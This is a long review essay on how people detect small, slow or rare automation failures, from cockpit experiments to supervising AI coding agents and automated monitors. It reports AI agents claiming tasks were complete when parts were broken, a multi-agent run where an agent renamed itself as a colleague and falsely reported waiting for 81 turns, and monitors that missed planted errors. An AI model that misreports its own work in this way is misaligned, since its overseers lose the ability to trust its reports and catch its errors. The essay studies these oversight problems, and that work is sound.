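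Changes in the supervisor can also look like changes in the system. If a reviewer goes from catching half of the errors to catching 80% of them, a system with a constant error rate of 10% will appear to go from 5% wrong to 8% wrong. It is more dangerous when a decline in the reviewer hides a decline in the system. If the reviewer's detection rate falls from 80% to 40% while the true error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the reviewer will find errors in 8% of outputs both before and after the change.

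## Do passive watching, other tasks and long watches make detection worse?

Even when the failures stay the same, a supervisor may detect fewer of them because automation has taken over the steering, other work competes for attention, or the watch has gone on too long. Researchers in the 1970s disagreed about whether people who only watch are worse at noticing failures than people who steer. Their experiments differed in the failures they used and in how much other work people had to do.

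### Steering a cursor or watching it

Wickens and Kessel saw reasons why either steering or watching could be better for detecting failures. People who steer a system can compare their own control movements with what the system does, so they learn precisely how it normally responds. They also feel their hands working differently after a change. But steering takes attention, and someone who adapts well to a change removes the visible error that would have revealed it. People who watch have only the display, but they can give it more attention.

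In their 1977 experiment, five student pilots either steered a cursor after a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. The failure was a sudden change in how the cursor responded to the controls. If nobody reported it within six seconds, the computer began returning the system to normal. All five students responded faster when they were steering. However, they reported more of the failures when they were watching, as the averages of their individual results show:

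| Second task | Failures reported when steering | Failures reported when watching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 69% |
| Easy extra tracking | 40% | 64% |
| Harder extra tracking | 35% | 52% |

Without a second task, the false-alarm rates were similar, at about 12% when steering and 14% when watching. Calculated from the averages, d′ was about 1.2 for steering and 1.6 for watching. Wickens and Kessel, who used a different measure of accuracy, described steering as faster and "only slightly less accurate". The students detected failures faster when steering but missed more of them, so this experiment does not show that steering is better overall.

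In a later experiment, Kessel and Wickens's *The Internal Model* had 18 students either steer or watch for three days, instead of switching between the two. This time, those who steered detected failures both faster and more accurately than those who watched. Their advantage on a combined score for speed and accuracy was about five times as large as in the first experiment. The watchers did about as well as those in the first experiment, so the larger advantage came from better detection by those who steered. Kessel and Wickens thought that switching had led the earlier students to rely on what they saw and neglect what they felt through the controls.

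Some of the students then changed roles for another three days. Those who had steered first were better at watching than people who had started as watchers. More practice alone probably doesn't explain this, because a group that watched for all six days did not improve in the last three. People who had watched first had only a small advantage when they began to steer, and it was gone by the second day. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, reported the same one-way transfer. Some of the harm from passive watching may therefore come from never having learned to do the task by hand.

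It is less certain that feel explains the advantage of steering. Gawron describes a follow-up in which Kessel and Wickens removed the joystick's resistance and found that detection did not get worse. People can still sense where their hand is when a stick moves freely, so this result weakens the explanation without ruling it out.

An earlier study by Young found an even larger disadvantage for watchers, who took two to five times as long to detect a failure as people who were steering. But Wickens and Kessel point out that Young's watchers were looking at another person's steering errors. When that person adapted to the failure, the watcher had less evidence of it.

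### Pilots landing without visibility

*Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings* (Ephrath and Curry, 1977) found the opposite. Fifteen professional pilots made simulated landings with no outside visibility. The researchers varied whether the autopilot controlled both the aircraft's sideways and vertical path, only one of them, or neither. They also varied the wind, from calm to a gusty tailwind.

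Pilots noticed a failure significantly faster when the autopilot was controlling the affected axis. According to Gawron, the only failures they missed were in an axis they were flying by hand. Their workload was lowest when the autopilot flew the whole approach (Gawron's review mistakenly reports the opposite). But detection times did not rise steadily with workload, so Ephrath and Curry concluded that flying by hand affected detection independently of workload.

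This may be because the failures in Ephrath's landing experiments, as Wickens and Kessel describe them, pushed the aircraft off its path but did not change how it responded to the controls. A pilot flying by hand in gusty air is always correcting small errors, and a failure can look like another one. Suppose the aircraft's position normally varies with a standard deviation of 10 metres by hand and 5 metres on autopilot. A failure that shifts it by 15 metres is then a change of 1.5 standard deviations by hand and 3 on autopilot, where it should be easier to notice.

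The student pilots in the 1977 cursor experiment did not have this advantage when they watched the autopilot. Wickens and Kessel had adjusted its time delay for each student until its errors matched the student's own. This made the comparison fairer, but it also removed one of the benefits of a good autopilot, which normally behaves steadily enough for a deviation to be obvious.

### Rouse's reconciliation

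Gawron quotes a 1981 proposal by Rouse that would reconcile the two results. Rouse proposed that steering helps if it provides cues to the failure and leaves the person enough attention to use them, and that otherwise it takes attention away from looking for failures. The students had one fairly simple task, and the failures changed how the controls responded, while the pilots were landing an aircraft and the failures showed on their instruments.

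Rouse proposed his idea to explain results he already knew, so those results cannot test it. A proper test would give people the same failure under light and heavy workloads, with and without useful cues from the controls.

The experiment by van den Eijkel and colleagues comes closer, because the same pilots faced the engine failure and the icing both when flying by hand and on autopilot. They noticed the engine failure equally fast either way, but from different cues. When flying by hand, 13 of the 20 noticed it from the aircraft's motion; on autopilot, only 2 did, and the rest noticed it from the instruments. The researchers thought that the autopilot had left pilots more attention for scanning the instruments, which could have made up for the weaker motion cues.

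Icing did not show on any instrument, so spare attention was less useful. Rouse's explanation also fits the small and uncertain advantage of flying by hand there. However, the two pilots who seem to have corrected for the ice without realising it show that steering can hide a failure.

None of these experiments tested the long, uneventful watches that worry critics of automation. The students faced about five failures in each two-and-a-half-minute trial, and the landings were short. People who detect failures well under these conditions may do much worse after an hour in which nothing happens.

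### Some second tasks interfere more than others

The effect of a second task depends on what it requires. Gawron reports that Wickens and Kessel gave people either mental arithmetic or extra tracking. Arithmetic made watchers worse at detecting failures, but extra tracking did not. For people who were steering, extra tracking did more harm. Wickens and Kessel concluded that watching relies mainly on perception and thought, whereas detecting failures while steering uses the same mental resources as making responses. If they are right, automation can change the kind of mental work a person does without reducing the amount.

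Micalizzi and Wickens (1980), in *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment*, tested this idea with a reaction-time task that people did alone or while watching an autopilot for failures. In some trials, a visual mask made the stimulus harder to see, and others required a more complicated response.

Micalizzi and Wickens found that the mask slowed people more when they were also watching the autopilot, but a complicated response added the same delay whether they were watching or not. With invented numbers, the mask might add 50 milliseconds to the reaction time when people do the task alone and 80 when they are also watching, while a complicated response adds 100 in both cases. This pattern suggests that watching competes for the same mental resources as reading the stimulus, but not with responding.

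The separation is not complete. In the 1977 experiment, the watchers' detection rate fell from 69% to 52% with the harder extra tracking, and their false alarms rose to about 18%. Kessel and Wickens found that extra tracking affected people in their second three days of watching but not those in their first three. Overall, it did more harm to people who were steering than to those who were watching. An early conference report by Wickens and Kessel, based on only three people, had concluded that the advantage of steering grew with a second task, but their larger experiment did not confirm this.

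These experiments probably understate the interference in a real cockpit or control room. Both tracking tasks appeared on one small screen, so people hardly had to move their eyes between them. A supervisor who has to turn to another screen or write in a logbook sometimes cannot see the display.

### After half an hour of watching

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a watch goes on. Most research on it uses simple displays and frequent signals, whereas automation may fail only once in a long session.

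In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested people on one failure in a 30-minute session. One group monitored automated engine gauges while steering and managing fuel. Another only monitored the gauges, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. In the group with several tasks and the group with the simple vigilance task, more people detected the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. People who only monitored the gauges did equally well in both periods.

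Half an hour of watching therefore does not always make detection worse. The busy group may have paid less attention to the gauges over time, and people doing the simple task may have lost interest. The gauges alone may have been interesting and easy enough to read that detection did not decline, but this is a guess. If nearly all the people who watched only the gauges caught the failure, as in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments, the task was too easy to show a decline.

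Supervising an automated car means watching a changing scene for a long time. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee and colleagues (2018) asked people to watch for road hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive. As the drive went on, participants detected a much smaller share of the hazards and took longer to respond to those they noticed. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, even though the car was doing the driving.

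The participants were looking for hazards that the automation might not handle, not for faults in its steering or braking. The decline could be smaller for a fault that makes the car drift, because the driver might feel the movement or see the lane markings shift. It could also be larger, because a hazard such as a badly parked car is visible even if the driver isn't thinking about the automation.

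### Tired operators and more capable automation

More recent work measures how people feel shortly before the automation fails. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students supervise simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half the students, the automation found conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to come too close) and changed the altitude of one aircraft. For the others, it only highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to decide whether to act. In both groups, the automation failed to deal with 6 of the 30 conflicts.

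Students with the more capable automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed than students with the less capable version, but the share they resolved did not differ significantly. Students with the less capable version raised more false alarms, so they may have been faster partly because they were more willing to act. They also had to judge aircraft pairs regularly, which may have kept them in practice. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

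Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student rated their workload one point above their own average, their odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. Someone who usually resolves 80% of such conflicts would then resolve about 70%. A one-point rise in fatigue reduced the odds by a factor of 1.40, which would lower the 80% to about 74%.

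When students trusted the automation more than they usually did, they resolved more of the conflicts it missed, which is the opposite of what one would expect from warnings about complacency. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that these students had become better at predicting what the automation would do. Their earlier study of the more capable automation had found that rising trust slowed people down, but they could not reproduce that result here. Trust ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an operator will catch the next failure.

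The ratings also cannot show that fatigue or workload caused the misses, because difficult traffic could have both raised workload and made conflicts harder to see. The pauses may have given people a rest that real controllers would not get, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of an unbroken 90-minute watch.

### Which failures would a tired or busy supervisor miss?

The answer depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose a small failure has a d′ of 2 and a large one a d′ of 4. At the start of the watch, the supervisor's criterion is 1.5 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for normal operation. Later in the watch, one of three things changes:

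| What changes | Small failures missed | Large failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 1% | 7% |
| Sensitivity falls by a quarter | 50% | 7% | 7% |
| The criterion rises to 2 | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Attention lapses during a fifth of episodes | 45% | 21% | 5% |

Missing many large failures suggests lapses in attention, as it does when failures are rare. An experiment could distinguish lapses from other causes of misses by presenting small and large failures both early and late in a watch and counting false alarms.

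According to Gawron's summary of vigilance research, people are better at detecting signals that are stronger, longer or more frequent. This agrees with the effects of size and base rate described earlier. But the summary does not show whether detection of large or frequent failures declines more slowly over a watch.

Lapses in attention could make either fast or slow failures harder to detect. If a lapse lasts ten seconds, a failure that does harm within two seconds may have done it before the supervisor looks again, whereas a slow one will still be growing. But a supervisor who has lost track of the normal reading may miss a slow drift and notice only a sudden jump. None of the long-watch experiments above compared fast and slow failures.

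There is some direct evidence on how second tasks interact with failure speed. In the lane-drift experiment by Mole and colleagues, the letter task reduced drivers' safety margin by the same small amount in fast and slow failures, which made it more dangerous in fast ones. But the failures' size and speed varied together, so the effect of a second task on small failures, independent of speed, remains untested.

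The base rate of failures may affect detection only when people also have other tasks. In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments, the automation's reliability could affect detection only when people also had to steer and manage fuel, and even then, whether reliability was high or low made no clear difference.

Much less is known about how passive watching interacts with the type of failure. Kessel and Wickens used one size of sudden change, and van den Eijkel and colleagues used two gradual problems that differed in more than speed. Steering should help most with small changes in how a system responds, since a person can feel those before any error appears on the display, and least when the failure looks like the person's own steering errors. Marquez and Ramirez varied both the level of automation and how often failures occurred, but they had only five pilots at each failure rate, so they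 could have detected only a very large interaction.

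## How well do people detect failures of AI agents and AI-generated work?

A pilot can compare the bank angle with level flight, and an operator can compare a gauge reading with its normal range. Someone who supervises an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a multi-step task, often has no such reference. If a developer asks an agent for a function that merges overlapping class times, nothing on the screen shows how far the code is from correct. To find out, the developer has to work out the correct output for some input, which is part of the job the agent was supposed to take over.

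Errors in AI-generated work can also be hard to see, because a false summary can have the same grammar and layout as a true one. An aircraft whose autopilot has failed, by contrast, eventually strays off course. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half (51%) found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 41% said they often encountered agents that reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken. More than two-thirds agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

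People therefore look for signs of correct work that take less effort to check. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result, though only watching it work is much like a pilot's monitoring.

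Relying on tests alone can be reasonable. Suppose 10% of an agent's outputs contain a defect and the tests catch 70% of the defects, so about 3% of the outputs that pass are defective. If a thorough check takes 20 minutes and finds 80% of the remaining defects, and each missed defect causes five hours of extra work later, checking saves time only when more than about 8% of the passing outputs are defective. But a developer who skips the checks doesn't find out whether the true share is 3% or 15%.

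### Code that passed its checks

*Looks Fine to Me*, the October 2026 study of coding agents, measured how often people catch defects that the built-in checks miss. Its 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and each used an agent to write six short functions in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct function, one with a silent defect that broke a requirement but passed the checks, and one that failed the checks visibly, with a comment pointing out the problem.

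Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. After the first round, the researchers showed them how their three solutions had done.

One function was supposed to add up each gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the defective version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance instead of zero.

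Outcomes were available for 71 of the 72 silent defects. Participants corrected 28 of these (39%) before handing over the code. In 34 of the 43 uncorrected cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was only slightly higher for corrected defects (4.30) than for uncorrected ones (4.12), so it was a poor guide to whether a defect had been corrected.

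The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people resolved the refund defect, but only one of 12 resolved a defect that merged back-to-back classes. More skilled programmers also seemed to do better. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

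### How participants missed the defects

The researchers traced what each participant did before handing over the code:

| What happened | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the built-in checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
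| Resolved the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, the participant never produced evidence of the defect. When participants did, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases. Most participants were therefore checking, but with tests that could not have exposed the defect. An attitude indicator shows a pilot the bank angle whatever the pilot is worried about, but a developer has to guess what might be wrong before choosing a test.

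The table also separates noticing a defect from correcting it. Participants noticed 32 of the 71 defects (45%), including four that they recognised but did not fix.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This does not show that spending longer would have helped, because correcting a defect and testing the correction also take time. Tasks that took longer on average did not have better detection. The class-merging task took an average of 8.7 minutes and the refund task only 6.1.

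### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A visible failure may make people check more carefully, and a single success may be enough to undo the effect. In interviews before the experiment, one person similarly said that they stopped evaluating the AI's work once it was doing a good job.

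The evidence for this is thin. The first group had 12 people and the second had six. Even if we treat every task as independent, 1 of 11 is compatible with a true rate as high as 41%, and 12 of 24 is compatible with a true rate as low as 29%. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty (p = 0.020), but the six people in the second group may have been worse at finding defects.

The counts are also slightly inconsistent. The overall rate after a visible failure is 40% of 35, or 14 resolved defects, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. One of the published significance tests (p = 0.023) matches 13 of 24 in the larger group, which would leave the conclusion intact. If the missing defect belonged to the smaller group instead, the same test would give a p-value of about 0.14.

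Overall, participants caught silent defects about as often when they came after a visible failure in the same round (40%) as when they came before one (39%). This comparison is imperfect because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

The defect rate was also far higher than most developers would see at work. Four of every six outputs were defective, and half of the outputs that passed the checks were defective, compared with 3% in the example above. Trusting outputs that pass the checks might work well for a developer on the job, but here it would have been a mistake half the time.

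On the other hand, participants had unusually good reason to be suspicious. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. One said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect a trap. Practice may also have helped. Developers don't get such results after three tasks at work, but the stakes there are often higher, and one participant admitted trying less hard because these tasks felt unimportant. The experiment shows that people can be confident and wrong after checking, but 39% is a poor estimate of the share of silent defects that developers catch at work.

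### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) documented 22 silent failures in a working personal-assistant system between 9 April and 2 June 2026. This Wu, an independent researcher who had no part in the developer survey, owns and operates the system. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac, uses language models to combine the information it collects, and sends the results as chat messages. Its 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks kept passing during most of the failures.

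The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days:

| Failure | How long it lasted | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The system stripped the text from its own replies | 13 hours | The user got no answer to any message |
| A component could not find a file it needed | 5 days | It ran without its filter and recorded no health scores |
| A monitoring script crashed | 7 days | Nothing was watching for the problems it covered |
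| A weekly review failed and sent leftover headings | Weeks | The user received filler that looked like a review |
| Backups to an external drive failed | 60 days | The drive received no usable backup |

In another case, error messages got into the material a language model was summarising. The model produced an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the user received it in a routine digest. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" because the error reaches the reader as fluent, believable text.

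A person reading the output as an ordinary user found about 70% of the failures, for instance by noticing that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. Unit tests found almost none, partly because failures that a test caught at once never entered the collection. Wu also warns that the 70% figure may be high because the operator was unusually attentive.

Slow onset does not explain these long latencies, because a job that doesn't run is wrong from the first day. Wu found that failures lasted longest in areas that no test covered, such as differences between the program as written and the program as installed.

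Infrequent looking can produce long latencies by itself. Suppose somebody inspects a system once a week and has a probability q of noticing a given failure each time. The average wait in days is

average latency = 7/q − 3.5

A failure that is obvious to anyone who looks takes 3.5 days to find. One that the person notices half the times they look takes 10.5 days, and one they notice one time in ten takes more than two months.

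Only part of the 60 days of failed backups was detection delay. For several weeks of that time, the operators already knew about the problem and were testing explanations, six of which turned out to be wrong. They were also misled because the operating system had blocked their diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the records listed as normal.

Wu's collection cannot be used to calculate a miss rate because it includes only failures that were discovered, and those still undiscovered may last the longest. It also covers only one system, and Wu and an AI collaborator both built that system and classified its failures.

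*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), a follow-up study, sorted 24 failures by whether they could be found by reading the text sent to the user. Three clearly could and five partly could. The other 16 left no such text, so the person who found most of the failures must often have noticed that something was missing. That is encouraging, given how often pilots overlooked a missing control action, but a missing morning digest is probably easier to notice because the user knows exactly when it is due. Wu also built an automatic reader based on past failures. It caught all six examples of patterns it was designed for and none of four new ones.

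### Do people inspect what agents do?

Detection also depends on whether people look. An agent may ask permission before it runs a command, opens a file or connects to another service, and these actions can do damage that never appears in the finished code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secret or sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Most developers (57%) said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, but only 20% logged or audited its actions.

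Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

People who had heard of problems were no more careful either. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. We would expect the opposite if people checked more when they thought failures were common. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. But people who know the risks may be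 more willing to admit their own lapses.

These are self-reports from volunteers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the paid-survey site Prolific, and "often" may mean different things to different people. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because the respondents had finished too quickly.

Usage records avoid some of these problems. Anthropic analysed a large number of sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. They may also have given the agent harder tasks, or interrupted it to add information.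 We could count the interruptions as detections only if the records showed which ones followed a real error.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports from the same research that users approved 93% of permission requests. This figure is secondhand, and even if it is accurate, we can learn little about detection from it without knowing which requests were harmful. If 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect supervisor approves 98% of requests, while a supervisor who approves all 20 harmful requests and rejects 70 harmless ones approves 93%.

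### Oversight as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study human oversight of AI. They argue that oversight can reduce risk only if people reliably detect errors, so researchers should measure sensitivity separately from readiness to report. They discuss how the task, the system and the person might affect each.

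The failures include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, which complicates the method because someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. If an AI shortlists 30% of the men who apply for a job and 20% of the women, it has failed by a standard that requires equal shares, but it may not have failed by one that requires equal treatment for equally qualified applicants. A supervisor also can't see this kind of unfairness in a single decision.

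*Looks Fine to Me* measures success only on tasks that contained a defect, so this measure can't separate sensitivity from criterion. If participants had also raised false alarms on about 5% of the correct functions, noticing 45% of the silent defects would correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5 and a criterion of about 0.9. If they had raised false alarms on about 20%, d′ would be only about 0.7 and the criterion about 0.5. Making people readier to report defects could prevent many misses with a modest increase in false alarms in the first case, but would produce many more false alarms in the second.

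The theory also fits this kind of work less well because it describes how an observer judges evidence, whereas these participants first had to produce it, and in half the tasks they did not. If they had correctly interpreted all the evidence they produced, they would have noticed only five more defects. If they had always run a test that exposed the defect, and recognised it as often as they did when they had evidence, they would have noticed about 61 of the 71. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose good tests may also have been better at reading the results. Still, an experimenter who calculated a single d′ would mistake a poor choice of tests for poor judgement, much as they would with the supervisor in the earlier example who checked only half of the episodes.

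Detecting failures is only part of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that definition, the participants who recognised a defect but failed to fix it did not oversee the agent effectively. The paper also distinguishes people who correct single outputs in real time from people who look for patterns over days or weeks. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and a hiring system like the one above would need people looking for patterns over time, since no single decision reveals the pattern.

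### What carries over from cockpits and simulators?

The effect of size carries over only if we can say what size means. For a piece of code, one possible measure is the share of inputs that give a wrong result. If this share is f, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen tests exposes the defect is

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With ten randomly chosen tests, the chance that at least one gives a wrong result is 89% if the software fails on a fifth of inputs, but only 10% if it fails on one in a hundred. Failures that affect more inputs are therefore easier to find, just as larger failures are on an instrument panel. Size is again different from harm, because the one input in a hundred that fails may delete a customer's records.

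*Looks Fine to Me* doesn't test whether the size of a failure affects how often people detect it. The visible failures were larger than the silent ones, but the built-in checks also flagged the visible ones. The silent defects differed from each other in many ways besides the share of inputs they affected.

Errors in text are even harder to detect, because a reader can recognise an invented crisis only if they know something about the facts. A large error can therefore be as hard to notice as a small one.

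Onset speed has no obvious equivalent in a single output, but it does in a long task, where later steps build on an early mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

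Wang and colleagues describe another run, in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A person watching could have noticed the mistake long before the run ended.

These results describe detection by agents and don't establish whether a person would have noticed the errors. An AI model also did the labelling. The median error came 67% of a run's length before its symptom, but Wang and colleagues placed the symptom at the final output or the end of the run, so this gap mainly shows that errors enter early. It is not evidence that errors grow slowly or that a human supervisor would miss a slow-growing error.

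In the developer survey, 65% of respondents had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time, which is the closest example of slow drift in the field data. The survey did not measure how long they took to notice or how many others had the same problem without realising it. A rise in the share of wrong outputs would also be gradual, and the phone-screen experiment suggests that people need many outputs to detect it.

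The effect of rarity is the most likely to carry over. The blood-cell and letter-search experiments, in which people often missed a larger share of errors when errors were rare, also used separate cases. The drop from 12 of 24 to 1 of 11, if it is real, would be consistent with this effect. But participants in the blood-cell and letter-search experiments could see everything they needed on one screen, whereas someone checking an agent's work has to choose what to test. A person who expects no failure may choose an easier test as well as demand stronger evidence of failure.

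As agents improve, their errors are also likely to become both rarer and smaller. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in 100 outputs, 15 obvious and 5 subtle, and its supervisor catches 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones. That is 15 of the 20, or 75%. A better agent makes 2 obvious errors and 4 subtle ones in 100 outputs. The same supervisor, checking just as carefully, catches 3 of the 6, or 50%. Fewer errors get through, 3 instead of 5, but someone looking only at the catch rate would conclude that the supervisor had become complacent.

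## What helps people catch failures that are small, slow or rare?

A remedy has to fit the reason people miss the failure. For example, a warning light can draw attention to a deviation that is hard to see, but it doesn't give supervisors a reason to keep checking when they almost never see a failure. Researchers have tested some remedies on people, but others exist only as models or proposals.

### Alarms for small failures

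An alarm helps most when a failure has few visible signs. In the 1968 Boeing 707 experiment by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots missed 29% of the failures in which the autopilot stopped working without a warning. When a caution light came on, they missed 18 of 144 (12.5%). The light made no clear difference for softovers, which moved the controls in front of the pilot. Pilots missed 2 or 3% of softovers with or without it.

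An automatic monitor also needs a criterion for raising an alarm, and designers usually set it low to avoid missing anything critical. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, such systems respond to the slightest deviation, and most of their alarms are false. The share of alarms that are genuine depends heavily on the base rate of failures. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. If 10% of outputs are wrong, two-thirds of its alarms are genuine. If 1% are wrong, only 15% are genuine, and if 0.1% are wrong, fewer than 2% are.

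Some alarms are accurate but useless. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* attributes these to small fluctuations, information irrelevant to safety, and closely connected equipment. These alarms still interrupt operators, because the sound breaks their concentration on whatever they are looking at.

People may respond to alarms more slowly or less often after many false ones, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Suppose a sensitive monitor flags 95% of failures but people act on only half of its alarms, while a stricter monitor flags 80% and people act on 90% of its alarms. People would deal with about 48% of failures with the sensitive monitor and 72% with the stricter one.

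The strength of this effect varies between experiments. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports two experiments in which people looked for hazards in road scenes. In the first, the warning sometimes failed to sound but never sounded without a hazard. The second added false alarms, and participants ignored the warnings, even in the condition with more reliable warnings. In some earlier simulator studies, drivers also complied less with warnings that were often false, but in others the number of false alarms made little difference. One study found a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

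### A second monitor can fail silently too

If 5% of an AI's outputs are wrong and a monitor flags 90% of those errors, only about 0.5% of the outputs it passes are wrong. The remaining errors are rarer and probably subtler, and a supervisor who looks only at flagged outputs will find none of them.

People may also check less because the monitor exists. Let s be the share of failures that a supervisor misses when working alone. Let m be the share that the monitor misses, and s′ the share of those that the supervisor then misses too. The monitor reduces the number of failures that get through only if

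m × s′ < s

If a supervisor working alone misses 40% of failures, adding a monitor that misses 10% helps even if the supervisor stops checking. A monitor that misses half of the failures helps only if the supervisor still catches more than 20% of the ones it misses.

Medical imaging provides evidence that people rely too much on such monitors. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested software that puts a box around suspicious areas of a mammogram. Her participants, who had no medical training, searched 1,000 images in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. Of those 100 images, the software marked the cancer on 60, the wrong place on 20 and nothing on 20. It also marked 225 of the 900 healthy images, so only about 20% of its boxes surrounded a cancer.

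In earlier experiments by Kunar and colleagues, a correct box helped people find the cancer, but they missed many more cancers when the box was in the wrong place or absent. Kunar therefore changed when the boxes appeared. People who searched the image before seeing the boxes missed fewer cancers than people who saw them from the start, and raised no more false alarms. Those who searched first missed 21% of cancers. In a separate experiment, people who could choose whether to see the boxes looked at them on only 34% of trials and missed 32% of cancers.

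Searching the image before seeing the software's boxes does not remove the problem entirely. Kunar cites an eye-movement study by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people who knew they would see the boxes afterwards looked at less of the image on their first search than people who had no software.

### From 10,453 findings to 243

Monitors can also produce more alarms than anyone can read, so some systems sort them by severity and show people only the most serious. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, using an AI system that checked the accounts of 120 fictional companies. The researchers planted an error, such as a total that did not add up, in the documents for 100 of the system's 220 runs. Monitors of the system's activity produced 10,453 findings. Fixed rules sent 243 of these to people and left the rest to automatic tracking.

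The 43-fold reduction is in how much people would have to read, and nobody measured whether they would detect more failures. Of the 243 findings, 220 came from one monitor that was counting hidden files the simulator had included by mistake. The monitors also produced the same pattern of findings whether or not the documents contained a planted error. A person who read all 243 findings would therefore have had little chance of finding the 100 errors, and no alarm would have shown that the monitors had missed them.

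The AI system missed the errors partly because one component treated every document as an invoice. This fault produced 10,057 of the findings, about 46 in every run. The rules rated each one as marginal, so none went to a person. Boston and colleagues already knew about the fault, but an operator who saw only the 243 findings would not have learned of it. A report that grouped repeated findings might have made the fault obvious, though the researchers did not test one.

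### A fixed reference for slow failures

When a failure develops slowly, a person's sense of normal can shift with it, so they need a fixed reference for comparison. An attitude indicator provides one for an aircraft's bank and pitch. An alarm can also provide one, but to warn early of a slow drift, its threshold has to be so close to normal that ordinary noise will trigger it.

Suppose a display gives one reading per second, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. An alarm set at 3 goes off by chance on about 0.1% of readings, and one set at 1 on about 16%. The lower setting catches a failure that grows by 0.1 units per second about 20 seconds sooner, but it catches one that grows by 1.5 units per second little more than a second sooner. Averaging the last nine readings cuts the noise to a third, so an alarm set at 1 goes off by chance only about 0.1% of the time. The average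 lags a steady drift by four seconds, which matters much less for the slow failure than for the fast one.

False alarms of this kind also reduce trust. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that an early alert is more likely to be false, because the danger may disappear, and that people comply less with the next alert after a false one.

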